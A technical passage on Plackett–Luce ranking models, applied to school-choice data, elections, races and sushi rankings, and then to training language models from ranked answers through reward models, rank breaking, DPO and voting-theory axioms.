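Limits on the length of the list cause another problem. Paris lets students list up to eight high schools, out of 10 to 17 in a typical district. A student who expects a favourite school to reject them may use the place for a safer one. Even without a binding limit, students may not bother to list a school they think is out of reach. Che and colleagues cite a study of Mexico City in which 20% of the students who named a selective school as their favourite in a survey did not put it first on their application. Fewer than 3% of these students used all 20 places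 on the form.

Such omissions can seriously distort the weights. Suppose A, B and C are schools with worths of 4, 2 and 1, and half the students know that their exam scores are too low for A. They leave it out and order B and C truthfully, while everyone else ranks all three. A then comes first on 6/21 of the lists, B on 10/21 and C on 5/21. An analyst who treats these first choices as true preferences gets the right first weight, ln 2, because the odds of B over C are still 2 to 1. But A now seems less attractive than B. The two schools differ only in the second feature, so the analyst estimates its weight as ln(10/6), or 0.51, instead of −0.69, and wrongly concludes that students like that feature.

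Some procedures also reward people for submitting a false ranking. Under immediate acceptance, which Boston used until 2005, each school first admits the children who ranked it first, and those places are final. A family that ranks a very popular school first and is rejected may find its second choice already full, so ranking the second choice first may be safer.

Nikhil Agarwal and Paulo Somaini (2018) treat such a list as a choice between lotteries. Each possible list gives a family some chance of a place at each school, and the family submits the list with the highest expected utility. To recover the utilities, the analyst must first estimate what families believe about their chances. Che and colleagues describe a study in New Haven that surveyed families about their chances and combined the answers with their applications. Families often relied on systematically mistaken beliefs. A survey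 can help distinguish a family that dislikes a school from one that thinks it has no chance there, since both may submit the same list.

### Using assignments instead of lists

Fack, Grenet and He (2019), in *Beyond Truth-Telling*, propose a weaker assumption for systems that admit students by a score the students know in advance, such as an exam result. They assume the final assignment is stable, meaning that every student gets their favourite among the schools their score qualifies them for. Students may leave any school off their list, as long as they don't end up with a worse place as a result.

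Che and colleagues give an example with four schools whose lowest admitted scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A student with a score of 0.7 qualifies for the first three. If the student is assigned to the second, stability implies that they prefer it to the first and third, but gives no information about how they rank the fourth.

With Gumbel noise, the assignment becomes the student's first choice from the schools within reach. In the three-school example, high-scoring students go to A, B and C in the ratio 4:2:1, and low-scoring students go to B and C in the ratio 2:1. Both groups fit the true weights, so the error from omitting A disappears. This works only if a student's score is unrelated to the noise. If high-scoring students care more about academic reputation, for example, the features must account for it.

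Stability is plausible in large systems because the lowest admitted scores become predictable, so students can tell which schools they could get into. It can also hold when students make mistakes. In Hungary, 17% of college applicants ranked a programme without a scholarship above the same programme with one, but correcting the mistake would have changed the place received by only 4% of them. In Paris, the data supported stability but not truthful ranking, according to the working-paper version of *Beyond Truth-Telling*.

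The choice of assumption matters most for forecasts. Che and colleagues report that Georgy Artemov and coauthors simulated a change in admission rules. Assuming that students would submit the same lists as before predicted the wrong assignment for 40% of them. Estimating preferences by assuming the match was stable, then simulating truthful lists, reduced this to less than 5%.

Estimation based on stability uses only one choice per student, so it loses most of the precision that a full ranking would provide. A student who qualifies for only one school provides no information. Fack and colleagues recover some of the lost precision by using the order of the listed schools, since under deferred acceptance students can't gain by listing schools out of their true order of preference, even when the list's length is limited. However, applying the ranking formula to the listed schools alone creates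 the same bias as in a website's top-two records, because an unattractive school is more likely to be listed when its noise draw is high.

Where lotteries decide admission, as they largely do in Boston and San Francisco, students cannot know in advance which schools would admit them. This gives them more reason to list schools truthfully, so the ranking model's assumption that lists reflect preferences is more plausible there than in Paris.

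### Preferences that change down the list

In *Rank-heterogeneous preference models for school choice* (2023), Awadelkarim, Seshadri and colleagues tested whether families choose their lower-ranked schools in the same way as their first. They fitted models to kindergarten rankings from 5,115 San Francisco households for 2017–18 and tested them on rankings for the following year. Families ranked about ten of 154 programmes on average in the first year and seven in the second.

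The starting point was again the Plackett–Luce model with features such as distance, bus routes, siblings and a match with the family's home language. The model also had a free constant for each school and each type of programme. These constants improved the fit but made it impossible to predict demand for new programmes, so the test excluded the programmes that opened in the second year, along with 804 households.

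One of two extensions of this model has separate weights and constants for each of the first ten ranks. It penalises squared differences between the estimates for neighbouring ranks to keep them from varying too sharply. This improved predictions of first choices but made little difference for lower ranks.

Most weights shrank towards zero at lower ranks, the same attenuation seen in surveys. The one exception was the weight on a school's share of pupils from poor households, which became more negative among families from areas with low test scores. Greater noise at lower ranks cannot explain this, because it would shrink every weight. A change in the mix of families might explain it, because only families who wrote long lists contribute to the estimates for the lowest ranks.

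The other version lets the programmes already listed affect the next choice. The systematic utility of programme j for family i becomes

V = δⱼ + β·xᵢⱼ + average of uⱼₖ over the programmes k already listed

Here δⱼ is the programme's constant, and uⱼₖ measures how much listing k raises or lowers the appeal of j. To avoid estimating a separate number for every pair, the model calculates uⱼₖ from two sets of ten numbers for each programme, which still adds 3,080 unknowns.

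This context model predicted the lists considerably better than the basic model. The two did about equally well on first choices, when nothing is on the list yet, but the context model did better from the second choice on. Most of the improvement came from families' tendency to list several programmes of the same type. For instance, a family that puts a special-education programme first will probably list others. Awadelkarim and colleagues also tried nested logit, with programmes grouped by type, but it barely improved on the basic model.

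The improvement could arise even if earlier choices don't influence later ones, because a first choice also reveals something about the family. In the earlier example of a train and two buses, half the travellers give the train a worth of 10 and half give it 1/10. Among all travellers who rank a bus first, 79% rank the other bus second, whereas the overall first-choice shares and IIA would predict only 39%. In a context model, listing one bus would appear to make the other more attractive, although each traveller's tastes stay the same. Awadelkarim and colleagues did not compare their model with a mixed one, because earlier school studies had found little benefit from mixing.

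The context model can help a district better predict the rest of a family's list once the district has seen the first few schools. It offers little advantage for forecasting first choices under a new policy, because the district has no earlier choices to work from.

### Ballots, races and search results

Seshadri and colleagues proved the error bound for full rankings and, in the same study, compared the plain Plackett–Luce model with a context model on other kinds of data. Neither model used features. Plackett–Luce gave each option a single worth, and the context model gave each option two sets of up to eight numbers. The comparison therefore tests the form of the ranking model, but it does not show which features matter to voters or make a driver fast.

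Their context model makes an option's utility depend on the options still unranked, instead of those already chosen. Awadelkarim and colleagues prove the two versions are equivalent if they add up the effects of the other options. The proof does not cover the averages used in the San Francisco model, because the number of options averaged changes at each stage.

Seshadri and colleagues fitted each model to four fifths of the data and calculated the log-likelihood of the remaining fifth, repeating this until every ranking had been in the test set once. The table gives the average loss (negative log-likelihood) per ranking, so lower is better. The last column converts the difference in loss into a ratio of probabilities for a typical ranking.

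| Data | Plackett–Luce | Context model | Ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes, Dublin North | 8.36 | 7.59 | 2.2 |
| Votes, Dublin West | 6.36 | 5.86 | 1.6 |
| Votes, Meath | 8.46 | 7.56 | 2.5 |
| Sushi | 14.24 | 13.47 | 2.2 |
| NASCAR races | 113.0 | 102.6 | about 33,000 |
| Search-engine results | 12.2 | 9.8 | 11 |
| Collection of complete rankings | 5.52 | 5.54 | 0.98 |
| Collection of incomplete rankings | 4.1 | 3.9 | 1.2 |

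The context model did clearly better on the votes, the sushi rankings and the races. The NASCAR ratio is so large because each race ranks dozens of drivers, and small improvements at each stage multiply. The gain on search results is less certain because both losses have standard errors of about 1. The extra parameters did not help on the collection of complete rankings.

The sushi result also shows that one shared set of worths can explain little about individual tastes. If all rankings of ten kinds of sushi were equally likely, the loss would be log(10!), or 15.10. Plackett–Luce lowers that by only 0.86, while the context model lowers it by 1.63, nearly twice as much.

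In the three Irish elections, the two models predicted the first candidate on a ballot about equally well, but Plackett–Luce fell furthest behind on the next few places. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that many voters list the candidates of one party and then stop. Once a voter has chosen one of a party's candidates, the others from that party become much more likely to be chosen next, but Plackett–Luce raises the probabilities of all remaining candidates by the same proportion. As with the school lists, this pattern could simply reflect lasting loyalties that differ between voters.

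A race result records performance instead of preference, so nobody leaves out a driver for strategic reasons or gets tired of ranking before reaching last place. But Gumbel noise may be skewed in the wrong direction for motor racing. A fast driver who crashes is ranked near the bottom, whereas Gumbel noise almost never produces a very low draw. The model can fit such results only by making the drivers' worths more equal, which understates how reliably the best drivers beat the others when they complete the race.

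## Ranked outputs in the training of AI systems

Economists fit the ranking model to learn what people value or to forecast what they will choose. Developers of AI systems use the same likelihood to train a language model to give answers people prefer. The options are several answers to one prompt, the question or instruction a user types. People rank the answers, the developer fits a reward function to the rankings, and further training adjusts the language model so that its answers receive higher rewards. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

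### From ranked answers to a reward

The reward of an answer is its systematic utility, β·x. For a robot, an engineer may choose the features x by hand, such as speed and distance from obstacles. For text, the features usually come from a language model, which turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers that its last layer combines into an output. The developer removes that layer, uses the list as x and learns new weights β for it.

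Features that depend only on the prompt cancel, so rankings cannot show whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another.

The best-known early example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. They split each ranking into all its pairs (6 for four answers, 36 for nine) and fitted the pair formula to those rather than the ranking formula to the full rankings, a method statisticians call rank breaking. When they shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data, because pairs from the same ranking are closely related. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step.

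### Why all pairs work and adjacent pairs do not

If three people each compared a different pair from the running example, they would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A with probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5 = 4/45. The opposite cycle is equally likely, so the three answers would form a cycle about 18% of the time. One person's ranking never contains a cycle, so its three pairs are not independent, but a likelihood that multiplies their probabilities treats them as independent.

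Fitting the pairs nevertheless gives the right weights in the long run. As Han and Xu point out, each pair on its own still follows the Bradley–Terry model, and splitting loses only the dependence between pairs. Suppose i beats j with probability p, and let d be the difference in their features. The pair adds (1 − p)d to the gradient if i wins and −pd if j wins, so at the true weights its average contribution is

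p(1 − p)d − (1 − p)pd = 0

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even when the terms are dependent, so the average gradient over all pairs is zero at the true weights. Since the log-likelihood is concave, the estimate approaches the true weights as rankings accumulate, which means the estimator is consistent.

It might seem better to avoid the redundancy by using only neighbours in the ranking: first against second, second against third, and so on. Hossein Azari Soufiani and colleagues showed in 2013 that this estimator is inconsistent. The ranking probabilities of the running example show what goes wrong:

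| Pair | True odds | Odds when the two are neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 50/29 ≈ 1.72 |
| B over C | 2 | 46/25 = 1.84 |
| A over C | 4 | 44/16 = 2.75 |

A and C are neighbours only when B is not between them. The neighbouring pairs therefore leave out the comparison of A with C in the most common ranking, A, B, C, where A ranks above C. With unlimited data, fitting the neighbouring pairs gives weights of 0.57 and −0.51 instead of 0.69 and −0.69.

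*Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) shows that a way of splitting rankings into pairs is consistent for the Plackett–Luce model if and only if it is a weighted combination of position-k breakings. A position-k breaking compares the option in place k with every option below it, and is consistent because independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) holds at every stage of the ranking. Using all pairs meets the condition because it combines the breakings for every place with equal weight. Using only neighbouring pairs fails because it leaves out comparisons such as first against third.

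Using all the implied pairs can also fail when people report less than a full ranking, a problem that *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) addresses. Suppose people name only the worst of A, B and C. Each answer implies that the other two options beat the worst one. C is worst with probability 64/105 and A with probability 11/105, so these pairs give odds of 5.8 for A over C, when the true odds are 4. Top-l rankings avoid this problem as long as every ranked option counts as beating all the unranked ones.

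In 2014, Bruce Hajek, Sewoong Oh and Jiaming Xu studied how efficient it is to split rankings into pairs when each option has its own free worth and each person ranks a random subset of the options. They proved that the error from fitting all pairs shrinks at the best possible rate, up to a logarithmic factor, so splitting can lose some precision without making the rate much worse.

### How much precision splitting costs

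Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed both estimators for a linear reward with fixed features. This simplifies InstructGPT, where training also changed the features. In their setting, people rank m answers to each of n prompts, each answer has d features, and both the feature vectors and the weights have limited length. If the data identify all the weights, the error of the full-ranking estimator satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

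‖β̂ − β‖_Σ ≤ C √( m⁴(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) )

Here C is a constant, and γ becomes very small if rewards can differ widely. The subscript Σ means that the error is measured on the answers in the data, as the root mean square error in the predicted difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt.

The bound for the all-pairs estimator has no factor m⁴ and a larger γ. Taken literally, the two bounds imply that splitting rankings into pairs is better, by a factor of at least 81 for nine answers. Zhu and colleagues think this is because the proof for full rankings is loose, and their large-sample result supports this. As n grows, both estimators become normally distributed around the true weights, and the full-ranking estimator has the smaller variance.

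Splitting rankings into pairs makes the estimates modestly less precise. In the running example, at the true weights, it raises the variance of the first weight's estimate by 8% and the second's by 1%. When the weights are zero, the full set of pairs keeps 94% of the information in a ranking of four answers and 88% in a ranking of nine. Zhu and colleagues also simulated between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine answers with three random features. The full-ranking estimator had the smaller error, and its advantage was greater with nine answers.

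### When a good fit leads to a bad choice

The reward is useful only if it leads the system to choose good answers. Zhu and colleagues show that weights can fit the data well and still lead to a bad choice, using four possible answers. Leaving out a feature that is always zero, the true weights are −1 and 0.1:

| Answer | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1 |
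| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

People compare answers 1 and 2 many times, but answers 2 and 3 only once. That one comparison is the only evidence about the first weight. With probability 0.27 it favors answer 2, although answer 3 is better, and the estimate of the first weight is then positive. Answer 1 then seems better than answer 4, and answer 2 better than answer 3, so a system that picks the answer with the highest estimated reward chooses answer 1 or 2. The true reward of either is at least 1 lower than that of answer 4. The average loss is therefore at least 0.27, however often people compare answers 1 and 2.

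This is compatible with the error bound because the bound averages over the comparisons in the data. A large error in the first weight affects only one comparison in n, so it barely raises the average.

The remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty and choose the answer with the highest value of

β̂·x − q √( (x − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − v) )

Here q shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and v is the feature vector of a reference answer, ideally a common one. The square root is large for answers that differ from the reference in ways the data rarely cover. If answer 3 is the reference, the penalty on answer 4 shrinks as comparisons accumulate, but the penalties on answers 1 and 2 do not. Zhu and colleagues prove that the loss then falls in proportion to 1/√n. In general, the guarantee requires the data to cover the best answer well, but not every other answer.

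This penalty is hard to compute when the reward is a whole neural network. Developers instead commonly penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, as Ouyang and colleagues did. Zhu and colleagues see their result as a theoretical reason for doing so.

### Training on rankings without a separate reward

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. It starts from the usual training goal: maximise the average reward, minus τ times a measure of how far the trained model has moved from the original. Suppose the best model for this goal gives answer y to prompt s with probability π(y|s), and the original model with probability π₀(y|s). The reward must then be

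r(s, y) = τ log[ π(y|s) / π₀(y|s) ] + τ log Z(s)

The last term depends only on the prompt. As *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) notes, it cancels at every stage of the ranking formula. The probability of a ranking therefore keeps its usual form, with a new definition of worth:

P(1, 2, …, m) = ∏ₖ wₖ / (wₖ + wₖ₊₁ + … + wₘ), where wₖ = [ π(yₖ|s) / π₀(yₖ|s) ]^τ

Training adjusts the language model itself to make the observed rankings more probable. If τ is 0.1, doubling an answer's worth requires making the answer 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as probable as under the original model. With two answers, the formula reduces to ordinary pairwise DPO.

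The worth no longer comes from a weighted sum of fixed features, so the log-likelihood need not be concave and training may stop at a local maximum. Zhu and colleagues' bound for pairwise comparisons with nonlinear rewards also contains a term that does not vanish as the data grow.

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* adds a correction to protect against wrong rankings. The correction depends on the gap in loss between the observed ranking and the least probable ranking of the same answers. The least probable ranking lists the answers from lowest worth to highest, so finding it doesn't require searching all m! orders. In the running example, the observed ranking A, B, C has probability 8/21 and the least probable, C, B, A, has probability 1/21, so the gap in log-loss is log 8, or about 2.08.

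### Experiments with full rankings and pairs

In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) compared several ways of training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model. They generated five answers to each prompt and ranked them with an existing reward model. Another AI model then judged the trained models' answers against reference answers. The table gives the percentage of wins on three sets of prompts. The first column is the second corrected for answer length, because judges tend to favour longer answers.

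| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 24.4 | 23.6 | 42.5 |
| Pairwise DPO | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 | 62.4 |
| DPO on all pairs from top-2 rankings | 33.0 | 38.5 | 29.6 | 52.0 |
| Ranking formula, first choices | 41.3 | 48.1 | 35.6 | 64.6 |
| Ranking formula, top-2 rankings | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 | 64.0 |

With the same top-2 rankings, the ranking formula did much better than splitting each ranking into all its pairs. A problem in training is a more likely cause of such a large gap than lost information. When five answers are about equally good, splitting a top-2 ranking into its seven pairs loses only about 1% of the information about a linear reward. The problem may be the same overfitting that Ouyang and colleagues saw when they scattered the pairs from each ranking through the training data.

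Training on top-2 rankings did not improve on training on first choices alone. The last two rows differ by less than their margins of error on three of the measures, and the top-2 rankings did slightly worse on the length-corrected measure. On that measure, the ranking formula also had no advantage over ordinary pairwise DPO.

Tang and Feng got their best results by replacing the Plackett–Luce model with a Mallows model, in which a ranking's probability depends on its distance from a central ranking. With top-2 data, the Mallows model gave a win rate of 53.0% on AlpacaEval, against 47.7% for Plackett–Luce. They tested longer rankings only with the Mallows model. Its win rates were 51.2% with first choices, 53.0% with the top two, 52.6% with the top three and 51.1% with full rankings. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the experiment does not show that longer rankings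 help or hurt.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, compared full-ranking and pairwise DPO using the same number of training steps. They measured the rank correlation between the model's ordering of five answers and the target ordering. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, the correlation was 0.031 before training, 0.100 after pairwise DPO and 0.113 after full-ranking DPO. On two other models, it was only 0.005 higher after full-ranking DPO than after pairwise DPO. Some of this gain may come from training on more data. A ranking of five answers contains ten pairs, so full-ranking training covers ten times as many comparisons if each step uses as many rankings as pairwise training uses pairs.

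Better rankings of fixed answers did not reliably lead to better new answers. Haldar and colleagues had an AI judge compare each trained model with its untrained version. The last row uses their own method, which trains the model to separate the distributions of higher-ranked and lower-ranked answers:

| Wins over the untrained model (%) | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
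| Full-ranking DPO | 56.5 | 51.3 | 68.9 | 48.6 |
| Mallows model | 58.8 | 61.7 | 83.2 | 50.8 |
| Separating distributions (total variation) | 81.2 | 65.8 | 94.8 | 55.3 |

Full-ranking DPO came last on all four models, and on the largest it did no better than leaving the model untrained.

A reward model supplied the rankings in both studies. It gives an answer the same score every time, so the data contain neither the disagreement nor the random variation that Gumbel noise represents. Haldar and colleagues also removed rankings in which neighbouring answers had similar scores. These experiments therefore test the ranking formula as a training method but provide no evidence on whether it describes how people rank answers. Rankings this consistent can lead to separation, where no finite weights fit best.

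### A reward that contradicts everyone

People who rank answers may also want different things. A basic requirement from voting theory is that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer should get the higher reward. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that fitting one linear reward to different people's pairwise comparisons can violate this requirement, even when each person's own ranking follows a linear reward.

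Their theorem applies to any loss that sums, over all people and pairs, a convex, nondecreasing function of the difference in reward. It covers the all-pairs method used for InstructGPT but not the full-ranking likelihood, whose denominators combine the worths of three or more answers. The proof contains a small error, which Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, describe as correctable.

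The full-ranking likelihood can fail in the same way, as a variation on Ge and colleagues' example shows. Ten people rank four texts. Nine of them have weights (1, 10) and the tenth has weights (−1, 0), and they all rank without noise:

| Text | Features | Utility for the nine | Utility for the tenth | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | (2, 1) | 12 | −2 | 3.35 |
| X | (1, 1) | 11 | −1 | 2.34 |
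| Y | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | (−0.1, 0.02) | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.07 |

All ten people rank Z above Y, but the weights that maximise the full-ranking likelihood, about (1.01, 1.33), give Z a lower reward than Y. Fitting all pairs gives weights of about (1.1, 0.7), which also give Z a lower reward. Adding more people with the same two sets of tastes would not correct this, because the likelihood would still peak at the same weights.

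The model ranks Z above Y only if the second weight is more than five times the first. Meeting this condition improves the fit only slightly, because Y and Z are nearly identical and moderate weights leave the odds between them close to even. Only very large weights could make the unanimous preference highly probable, but they would make the tenth person's ranking almost impossible. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this effect to a limited budget, since disagreement limits the size of the weights, which are then fitted mainly to comparisons between very different answers.

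Confusing Y with Z would do these people little harm. But training searches for answers with high rewards, and it may find some that are far from anything people ranked. A text with features (10, −2) would have a fitted reward of 7.4, more than twice that of W. Yet its utility would be −10 for all ten people, so each of them would consider it worse than any of the four texts they ranked. A penalty for moving away from familiar answers is therefore useful here too, although the problem here comes from disagreement rather than a shortage of data.

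### Replies to the unanimity objection

The problem disappears if every answer has its own free worth. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues proved this for pairwise comparisons in 2020. For full rankings, it follows from the minorise–maximise formula, in which an option's fitted worth is the number of stages it won divided by the sum of 1/W over the stages at which it was available. If everyone ranks Z above Y, then Z wins at least as many stages as Y and is available at no more of them. Z must also win more stages or be available at fewer, because in each ranking Y either comes last, and so wins no stage, or stays available longer than Z. Z's fitted worth is therefore higher than Y's whenever the best-fitting worths are finite. But free worths are of little use for training a language model, because training requires rewards for answers that nobody has ranked.

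Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail when the reward is more flexible, either a polynomial of any fixed degree or a network with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. They also prove that fitting pairs with a linear reward respects unanimity, even for answers outside the data, if the differences between compared answers all have the same length and point equally in all directions in the feature space, and some further conditions hold. Real answers are unlikely to be so evenly spread, but a developer could select or reweight comparisons to come closer. The fitted reward can still contradict the preferences of a majority.

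Hollender and Kraiczy also doubt that unanimity matters much with many human raters, who will rarely all agree. They think it matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty. An answer that is better than another on every principle should then clearly get a higher reward.

Ge and colleagues propose replacing the likelihood with a voting rule that scores each answer by how many others it beats by majority vote. The rule fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the highest-scoring answer that some linear reward can put in that place without violating a unanimous preference. The resulting ranking matches the majority on every pair when a linear reward can do so. However, the rule requires the majority preference for every pair, while in practice each person compares only a few answers.

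Nasipuri and colleagues keep the linear reward but add a separate correction to each answer, and find the smallest total correction that satisfies the unanimous and majority preferences. A new answer has no correction, so its reward comes from the weights alone, and a second version therefore also penalises violations by the linear part. On a data set that records each person's judgements separately, this version's linear reward violated 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences in total than one fitted to pairs in the usual way.
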